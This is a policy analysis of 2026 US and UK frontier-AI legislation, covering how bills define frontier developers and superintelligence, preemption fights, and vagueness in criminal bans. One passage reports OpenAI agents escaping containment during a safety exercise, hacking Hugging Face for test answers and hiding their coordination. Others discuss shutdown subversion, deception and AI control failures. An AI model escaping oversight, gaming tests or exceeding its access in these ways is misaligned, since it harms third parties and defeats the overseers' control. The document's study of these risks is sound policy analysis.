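The dollar figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. Fifty million dollars over three years is less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the revenue threshold in SB 53, so the spending test mostly determines which developers fall in the middle tier. The spending test also helps address a concern in the California Report about huge companies that are only experimenting with AI. A retailer with $100 billion in annual revenue that trained one frontier model and spent $300 million on AI would be a large frontier developer in California, but would be in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act.

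The bill counts money that a developer has paid or owes for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the developer's accounts treat the cost. If a company buys $4 billion of chips for training and its accounts spread the cost over four years at $1 billion a year, the bill still counts the full $4 billion at once. The company therefore can't delay moving into a higher tier by choosing a different accounting method.

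Some cases remain arguable. If the chips spend half their time answering customers' questions, a use not on the bill's list, perhaps only $2 billion of the $4 billion should count. The total for a company with $7 billion of other AI spending would then be $9 billion instead of $11 billion, below the $10 billion test.

The drafters were less careful with the wording around the numbers. The bill defines an "affiliate" as a company that, "through an intermediary", controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Legal definitions usually cover direct control too. Read literally, this one would exclude a parent company that owns a laboratory directly, and the parent's revenue would not count toward the laboratory's tier. The bill also numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but later refers to them by letter, so "subsection (l)" apparently means the twelfth. A committee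 could easily fix both errors.

### Three developers under both texts

The next table shows how both texts apply to three invented developers that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It assumes that the June draft measured revenue by calendar year in both tiers.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $60 million, or $20 million a year | $300 million | Not covered | Frontier developer |
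| Laboratory without sales | None | $6 billion | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Giant | $90 billion | $60 billion | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |

The July bill counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. The start-up meets only the revenue test and the laboratory only the spending test, so neither is a large developer, though both would be if meeting one test were enough.

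The July bill only partly closed the gap for the laboratory. Even if its investors paid for $60 billion of training, it would stay in the lowest tier until it had revenue. A frontier developer in that tier publishes a report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to outsiders, so a laboratory that keeps its models to itself has nothing to publish. It must report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to regularly send the government summaries of the risks from using its models internally. That duty is the most relevant to a laboratory that uses its models only internally, but it applies only to large developers.

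Now suppose the laboratory starts selling a product in January and earns $5 million a month. The bill's thresholds apply to the totals on the first day of each month. On November 1 the laboratory has earned exactly $50 million, which is not "in excess of" the threshold. On December 1 it has earned $55 million and becomes a large frontier developer. It must then publish a safety framework within 90 days or within a year of the law's enactment, whichever is later.

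The July bill places lighter requirements on medium-sized companies than the draft did. A company with $800 million in annual revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years would have been a large developer under the draft, which required licensed verifiers to examine such companies every six months. Under the July bill it is still a large developer, but it needs only an annual audit of whether it has followed its own safety framework. Only very large developers need a review by a verification organization, which also judges whether the framework is good enough.

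The sponsors thus extended the lightest duties to more companies and the heaviest duty to fewer. The tests in both versions are about equally precise, so the revision is poor evidence on whether precision wins votes.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could issue regulations raising the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years but could not lower them.

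This limit fits poorly with the bill's instructions for setting the thresholds. The under secretary must aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, and must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Under the limit, the under secretary could recognize the danger but have no power to cover those models.

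SB 1047 had a similar weakness because its cost floor made most reductions in the compute threshold pointless. The FRONTIER Act makes the limit explicit by letting only Congress extend the law to companies below its thresholds. The EU's AI Act doesn't give companies that assurance. The assurance probably makes the FRONTIER Act easier to pass, but also makes it more likely to become outdated as AI develops.

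### When the government may stop a model

The July bill added a power for the secretary of commerce to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The power applies to developers in every tier, so the start-up and the laboratory became subject to it when the bill dropped the revenue floor. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

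The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model providing help, not available publicly, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evading human control. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks leaves out attacks in which criminals direct each step. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover those attacks if the model had helped the criminals build the cyber weapon.

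The July definition is narrower than the one in June because it added the words "single incident." Suppose a model attacks 30 hospitals separately over a year and two patients die in each attack. The June draft would have allowed an official to add up the 60 deaths. Under the July bill, the official would have to argue that the whole campaign was one incident.

"Imminent" is much vaguer than these numbers. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Any risk that exists today is arguably "present", even if the harm is years away, so this definition may add almost nothing to that of an ordinary catastrophic risk. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean the harm is close. The bill limits the damage from this uncertainty by making provisional orders expire after 45 days and letting developers seek a quick hearing, where the government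 must justify the order.

Anthropic proposed a narrower power in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's main test would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. A model about to help terrorists make nerve gas could meet the FRONTIER Act's test, but this account of Anthropic's list does not include chemical weapons.

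The draft also relied on evaluators whom developers could pay, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, and it would have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. The dispute is partly about how to define the dangers that justify government action, rather than which companies count as frontier developers.

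### The fight over state laws

House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though Trahan, a Democrat, had helped write it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) treated the effect on the states as the main news, as its title suggests. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told reporters he liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it "does not justify preempting states' ability to pass their own AI safeguards".

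In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. This objection is especially useful evidence because Bullock co-wrote the Institute for Law & AI's study of how to define frontier models and might be expected to notice a bad definition.

A preemption clause also has to define which state laws it displaces. The draft preempted state laws regulating "development" and left states free to regulate what happens after a model is deployed. FPF warned that many laws do not fit neatly into either category. A state could probably ban companies from offering children a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because offering a product comes after deployment. If the state instead required developers to train and test the model to avoid such answers, a company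 could argue that the law regulated development. The clause was far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which the Senate had removed by 99 votes to 1, but it raised a similar problem for legislators who wanted to protect particular state laws.

In July the sponsors replaced "development" with a list of subjects on which states could not impose new obligations on developers: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting for frontier AI. The clause would leave in place general laws, rules on using AI, and laws protecting minors. It was clearer and narrower than the draft's clause, but it had no expiry date, while the draft's would have expired after three years.

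The word "new" was still ambiguous. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act describes a ban on "new" obligations, but its examples of the kind of law the ban targets are SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which already existed. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028. An auditor would not know whether that requirement was old, because the state had already enacted it, or new, because nobody had yet had to comply.

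Support grew after the rewrite. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Trahan welcomed the backing of the consumer group Public Knowledge and said the sponsors had worked to address the group's criticisms of the draft. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which wants competing private verifiers to check AI companies, also praised the bill in a release on the same site, saying, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Freedman was defending flexible duties, but the bill's scope still rested on fixed numbers.

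The Foundation for American Innovation attacked Blackburn's draft law in March, including its Energy Department testing program, but its newsletter Policy Gradients called the FRONTIER Act unusually promising. Both texts start with developers who train models above 10^26 operations, so that threshold can hardly explain the different reactions. The foundation's complaints about duplication and lack of funding did not apply to the June draft, which put AI oversight in the Commerce Department and, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte, authorized $100 million a year for the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The comparison is imperfect because the FRONTIER Act also has size tiers, but the choice of agency and the duties seem to have mattered more than the threshold.

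Other groups wanted more than a clearer preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) summed up its position in the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The letter to the Senate

Senators were negotiating their own framework by September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

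Two days later, on September 16, a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The letter, published by ARI (2026), set out what the signatories considered the minimum for any federal law:

- The government, and not AI companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluations and audits must be mandatory.
- States must remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

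The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media. Public Knowledge also signed, asking for stronger terms even though it supported the FRONTIER Act. The signatories referred repeatedly to "advanced AI" but neither proposed a definition nor objected to one.

The letter is good evidence that these groups cared most about duties and state powers. It is weaker evidence that they were content with a particular threshold, because a short letter to party leaders is an unlikely place to argue about 10^26 operations or a 36-month revenue test. The signatories also wanted stronger regulation, and a company just above a threshold would have made different demands.

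Still, Steinhauser and Bullock publicly objected to preemption, and Hashim to Anthropic's narrow grounds for blocking a model, rather than to the bill's scope. The companies most likely to complain about scope had already spent a year under SB 53's threshold or preparing for it, so they had less reason to fight over a familiar number, particularly in a bill whose heaviest duty fell only on the richest developers.

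### Bills that leave state laws alone

By December, legislators had largely conceded that federal law should leave stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override those laws, and the writers called this a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable.

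| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on state laws | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Would block laws on model development for three years | Draft; its core became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Would block new state duties on three subjects | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Would override some laws | Pitched privately, then leaked |
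| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan, a Democrat | Leaves stronger laws in force | Summary released November 19 |
| SAFE AI Act | 2 Democrats, 1 Republican | Leaves stronger laws in force | Outline released November 19, then a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff, a Democrat | Leaves stronger laws in force | Introduced December 3 |

Dropping preemption may have cost Trahan some Republican support. Obernolte, who co-led the July bill, was not formally on the revised one, though Trahan said they were still talking. But not every Republican required preemption. Celeste Maloy of Utah joined Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

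All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, test advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would require much more of developers than the July FRONTIER Act would. Hashim and colleagues compared the proposals' duties, enforcement and sponsors but said little about the thresholds that determine which developers are covered.

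Scope would matter more under the new bills, however. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. His office, quoted by Targeted News Service, described the bill as covering "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". If a licensing law used 10^26 operations as its test, a company could immediately release a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but would have to wait for approval to release one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. Under SB 53, exceeding the same threshold mostly means more paperwork. Such a licensing law would therefore give developers a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold and to lobby over where Congress set it.

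The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to limit how fast AI advances by setting "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Inputs such as compute are easier to measure than capabilities. Suppose the center lets each developer double its training compute every year. A developer at 2 × 10^26 operations could use 4 × 10^26 the next year. But if better methods also halve the compute needed for a given ability, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with 8 × 10^26 operations using the old methods, a fourfold increase. A limit on capability would account for better methods, but the center would first have to decide how to measure capability.

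The bill would leave the hard part of the definition to an agency. If the bill advanced, companies would have good reason to fight over that wording, which could limit their next model even if they already met every safety standard.

The revised FRONTIER Act would be the least strict of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on private verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. Targeted News Service reported that when Trahan released a summary of the revision, her office promised the full text later.

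None of these proposals had become law by December 4. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January 2027, when sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. Control would give Democrats more say over preemption, but a bill would still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

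## Bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

Hawley and Blumenthal defined superintelligence so that a department could study it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed making it a crime to build superintelligence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. They published a summary of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and the full text on September 23. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim but a very different definition.

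### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

In their summary, Sanders and Casar gave two definitions of artificial superintelligence, and a system had to meet only one. The first covered AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. The second covered AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

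Hawley and Blumenthal had also used "match or exceed", but their definition required two other abilities, including working autonomously for long periods. The summary left out those two conditions, so a system that equaled people at many tasks would count as superintelligent even if it did nothing without instructions.

The sponsors gave narrower descriptions elsewhere that day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Sanders wrote of "an artificial mind smarter than any human". A model about as good as an average lawyer, accountant and programmer would arguably fit the summary but neither of these descriptions.

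The full text is closer to the press release. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the full text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose evaluators compare a model with professionals in 100 fields and find that it does better in 30, equally well in 40 and worse in 30. The model would be banned under the summary's wording, because it matches or exceeds professionals in 70 fields, which is surely a broad range, but not under the later definition, because it exceeds them in only 30. If the next version turned 25 of the ties into wins, it would exceed professionals in 55 fields and be banned under the later definition.

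"Exceed" is also hard to measure. If judges compare the model's work with a professional's 100 times in one field and prefer the model's 51 times, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a narrow win from a tie. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 9,600 comparisons in each field.

### Precursor characteristics

The documents of September 3 also differed on how the bill would treat dangerous abilities. According to the press release, the systems it would ban include those that can subvert shutdown commands. According to the summary, a new federal agency would instead supervise the removal of such abilities from AI systems.

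Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that it names six. The full text bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them, and deployment includes use inside a company.

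The list begins with an AI system's capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. It also includes circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

The list of precursors is meant to let the government act while a system is still manageable. A law that applies only to a finished superintelligence may apply too late, since the sponsors' concern is that people could not control such a system. But each item on the list depends on a prediction that the ability could lead to something nobody has yet built, and some items cover a lot of ordinary software. For example, a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. Its maker could argue that bluffing at cards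 could never lead to superintelligence, but that defense works only if a listed ability must also meet the general "could lead to" test.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it defines, Stan reports, as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This threshold gives the pause an exact scope, while the bill's outright bans depend on much vaguer descriptions.

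### Does the ban reach models already on sale?

OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders and Casar published their summary. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. OpenAI's definition of that term requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If Brockman meant that definition and Astra meets it, the model probably met the summary's test when it was released, and perhaps also the stricter test that followed.

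As with the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, whether a model qualifies depends largely on which humans the evaluators compare it with. Today's best models would probably beat an average adult at most written tasks, but it is much less certain that they would beat the leading expert in each field.

The question is easier to answer for the precursor list, because a model needs only one of the listed abilities to qualify. Reason found the best evidence in the sponsors' September press release, which described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI" and to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason notes that people could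 argue about whether this is "greatly" accelerating research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

Defenders of the bill can reasonably reply that "the process" of AI research could mean the whole process, from choosing a question to interpreting the results. Then a program that writes code for an experiment would automate only one step and stay legal. The bill's charter requirement also supports this narrower reading. After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the new department. If the precursor ban already covered nearly every advanced model, the department would have almost nothing to charter, and courts usually avoid readings that make other parts of a law pointless.

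Some supporters might prefer the broad reading, since Sanders wants to "hit the brakes" on the models companies are building now. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Because the ban includes possession, a broad reading could also cover a hobbyist who had downloaded an open model, which neither sponsor seems to have intended.

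### Fair notice and 20 years in prison

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long read this to mean that a criminal law must let ordinary people know what it prohibits and must not leave police and prosecutors to decide that for themselves. A law that fails either requirement is "void for vagueness". In 1926, the Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the current daily wage in the locality. It ruled that people had to "necessarily guess" at the law's meaning, because wages varied and nobody could tell where a locality ended.

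Judges apply the rule against vague laws more strictly as penalties rise. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. It also noted that a law is easier to defend if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

The federal law in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) is closer to the Sanders–Casar bill. It added years to the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as fleeing from police in a car, and estimate how dangerous it was. The Supreme Court struck the clause down after trying to interpret it for nearly a decade, but said that most laws that require judging the risk of someone's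 actual conduct were still valid.

It helps the precursor ban that it concerns actual systems, because a jury could examine what a particular model did in tests. But under the general definition, the jury would also have to decide whether an ability "could lead to" superintelligence. Experts disagree about that and have no past cases to guide them. A court might save the bill by limiting it to the listed abilities, much as the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks in 2010.

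Reason points out that the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. Developers often can't predict a model's abilities before they train it, so the head of a project may know there is some chance the model will develop a listed ability. A requirement of intent would protect that person, but a recklessness standard might not, depending on how large a chance counts as substantial.

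Heavy penalties also make a vague law broader in practice. Suppose a company's lawyers see a 10 percent chance that a court would apply a law to its new model. If the penalty is a $1 million fine, the expected cost is $100,000, and a large developer will go ahead. But hardly any engineer would accept a 10 percent chance of 20 years in prison. The company would also face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve it. Developers would therefore avoid building many models that a court would have allowed. People who want a pause would welcome this, but it gives others a reason to oppose the bill.

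### Britain's definition

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, drew up Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The bill applies to systems that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because they are able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would also monitor and restrict their precursors, create crimes punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

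This definition depends on whether an AI could prevent the authorities from doing their jobs, not on how it compares with people. A model could outperform every mathematician in the country and remain legal if it lacked that ability. That avoids most of the objection about human-level AI. A fairly unintelligent program might also meet the definition if it could disable the computers of the police and emergency services.

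The next table applies the American and British definitions to four invented systems. For the British bill, it considers only the main definition.

| System | US summary, September 3 | US definition of superintelligence, September 23 | US precursor ban | British bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals professionals in most fields, has no listed ability | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Automates AI research, ordinary at everything else | No | No | Yes | Probably not |
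| Hacks past security and can shut down police computers, no other skill | No | No | Yes | Arguably yes |
| Beats experts in most fields, including AI research, and obeys its operators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

The last system is hard to classify under the British wording. The definition depends on what a system can do, so an obedient system could still meet it, and one with that much skill could probably subvert a government if its operators told it to.

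Recent incidents would also be hard to classify. Axios reports that in July, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their coordination. The agents circumvented human supervisors, but whether they showed an ability to circumvent "relevant human authorities" depends on whether that phrase means only public bodies or includes a company's own safety staff. Prosecutors would then have to show that the same ability could seriously damage national security.

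Sobel told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. The main definition requires none of these abilities, though a system that had them would be more likely to meet it.

British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. The European Convention on Human Rights requires criminal laws to be reasonably clear, but a court that found a breach could only interpret the act as narrowly as its words allow or declare it incompatible with the convention. Drafting errors would therefore be harder to remove after passage. The bill is unlikely to pass, however, because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, the kind proposed by legislators outside the government. Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law.

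### Banning what people can measure

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms in their bill to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their definition could also follow nuclear agreements, many of which control quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. A group of exporting countries restricts sales of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. An inspector can apply either number without deciding whether a weapon threatens humanity.

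A bill could treat AI precursors the same way. It might ban any system that completes, without help, half of 200 published research tasks that each take an expert a week, instead of banning the capacity to automate AI research. A developer could then run the tests to find out whether its system was legal.

But publishing the test's tasks would let developers train a model to fail them. Keeping the tasks secret would prevent this, but it would mean convicting people under a test they could not see. Developers can also run the test only after building the system, when they may already have committed the crime.

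The bill presumably uses training compute for the pause because it avoids the timing problem. As a permanent criminal threshold, 10^25 operations would be precise but far too broad for most legislators, because many existing models exceed it. A fixed number works better for plutonium because the amount a bomb needs changes little, whereas developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The nuclear figures also trigger inspections and export controls but don't by themselves send anyone to prison, so an error of a kilogram does less harm than an error in a criminal definition would.

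### Tegmark's alternative and Ball's objections

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks a law can stop dangerous superintelligence without defining it. He argued this in a 2025 debate with Dean Ball, the analyst who had called the Hawley–Blumenthal program a federal veto on AI. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (Bhatti, 2025) describes their arguments.

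Under Tegmark's proposal, a company would have to show independent experts that its system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, can't overthrow the government and won't escape human control. He compares this to the approval of medicines. In the United States, a drug's manufacturer has to run trials, measure the side effects and persuade regulators that the benefits outweigh them, but the law doesn't list the birth defects that a drug must not cause.

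Requiring approval before release would largely solve the problem of fair notice. The crime would be releasing a system without approval, and any company would know whether it had approval. The law would still need to specify who has to apply, so that a small business wouldn't need a safety case for a spreadsheet. It could use a compute threshold as a filter, as SB 1047 did.

Setting the standard of proof is harder. Tegmark's model is nuclear power, where companies must show that the chance of a catastrophic meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, according to Bhatti. Engineers estimate that chance by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, because establishing it from operating history with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. AI developers have no comparable figures for the ways a model might deceive its operators.

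Tegmark's standard could therefore work as a ban on the most capable systems. Bhatti reports Tegmark's finding that a leading proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, fails 92 percent of the time even in optimistic scenarios. Tegmark would accept a ban, since he opposes building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can control it and the public supports it. Legislators who object to a ban would probably notice that this one contained no definition they could dispute.

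Ball objects mainly to bans that depend on a definition. He imagines a future GPT-7 that solves centuries-old mathematical problems, does a century of science in a decade, speeds up AI research, and outperforms every lawyer and software engineer. It would be superintelligent by any reasonable standard, but Ball doesn't think it would necessarily be beyond human control. He argues that a definition broad enough to cover it would ban something wonderful, while one narrow enough to exclude it would prohibit almost nothing.

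Part of this example has since come true. Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in November 2026 that frontier models make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars (Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*). This supports Ball's claim that great ability in one field need not lead to disaster. It also makes the downside of a broad definition easier to see, because the ban might stop work that models already do.

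The dilemma is much weaker against a definition based on danger. Britain's bill would exclude a GPT-7 that had no means of subverting the authorities, but would still prohibit some systems. Ball favors rules for systems that could help with biological weapons or catastrophic cyberattacks, because people can test for those abilities. Two of the American bill's precursors are abilities of this kind. He would presumably object to banning such systems outright and to banning their possession or funding.

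Tegmark's alternative avoids the dilemma too, but Ball has other objections to it. A drug regulator approves a product for a particular use, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so the applicant can't list every use it must prove safe. Established industries and unions might also claim that a threat to their business or jobs is a safety risk. Ball worries most that approval would concentrate power in a small group of officials and favored laboratories. He also doubts that China would accept the same limits. Tegmark replies that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to forbid a technology it could not control.

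Ball and Tegmark also disagree about whether AI that improves AI is a warning sign, which matters for the bill's first precursor. Ball points out that people have always used iron tools to make better iron and computers to design better computers, without losing control of either. Tegmark answers that people directed each of those cycles, whereas a machine better than humans at every task, including AI research, could improve itself faster than they could guide it. If Ball is right, the capacity to automate research doesn't show that a system is dangerous, and a ban on it would mostly stop useful work.

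Ball would rather rely on lawsuits, voluntary standards and experience, as societies did with cars. Tegmark thinks this works only if people can still learn from an accident after it happens.

### Leaving the line to a department

Congress could instead let an agency decide which abilities are too dangerous. The Sanders–Casar bill partly does this for systems it doesn't ban. Roll Call reports that companies would submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it to the public, under rules the new department would write with advice from a board of experts.

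Congress can let an agency help define a crime, as it does in drug law. The attorney general may add a substance to the list of controlled drugs, which makes it illegal to make or sell. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the power to add substances temporarily. The government must publish the listing first, so people can find out what is forbidden. If Congress expressly gave it the power, a department could publish tests for each precursor in the same way and revise them as models changed.

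Legislators would then be voting for prison terms without knowing exactly what would lead to them, and trusting whoever ran the department. The end of the pause has a similar weakness, because it depends on the department being "fully staffed", in Stan's paraphrase. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it early by declaring a small staff complete.

### Who endorsed the ban and who held back

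Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither of them discussed the definition in these statements.

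The Alliance for Secure AI, which had opposed preemption in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that a "more measured approach is necessary". He did not criticize the bill's wording. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China, which suggests that he was more concerned with what the bill would do, and in what order, than with how it was worded. Casar acknowledged that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

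Changing "match or exceed" to "exceed" won no visible support, and Steinhauser withheld support after seeing the narrower version. But this is weak evidence about the effect of narrowing the definition, because the same text added the precursor ban, which covers many systems that the summary's definition would have missed.

Definitions drew more criticism once they determined what was illegal. Reason had attacked Hawley and Blumenthal's bill without mentioning its definition of superintelligence, which affected only a study. The magazine's article on the Sanders–Casar bill is mostly about definitions. Reason opposed both bills, so the difference shows which arguments opponents find useful, but not that a clearer text would have won them over.

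ABC News said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. The sponsors may not have expected the bill to pass soon. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported that progressives saw the issue as a priority for possible presidential candidates as well as for Congress.

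By November Casar was considering a narrower bill. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, might attract some Republicans in the next Congress. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. But Reason notes that that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. If the narrower bill borrowed the existing bill's phrase "automate or greatly accelerate", it would drop the other precursors but keep the wording that Reason found easiest to criticize.

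### When every AI system is "Super Intelligence"

The day before Sanders and Casar released their text, Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. On September 29 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use the name "Super Intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order did not change the legal definition of AI. By the next day NIST, the federal standards agency, had updated *Super intelligence* (2017), an overview of its AI work, which describes the agency's "super intelligence efforts" in research, testing and standards.

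A spam filter is therefore Super Intelligence in the government's official vocabulary, but its legal status has not changed. Hammond's team at the Foundation for American Innovation also adopted the new name, but used it only for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts "along multiple dimensions". Hammond contrasts these agents with chess engines and spam filters.

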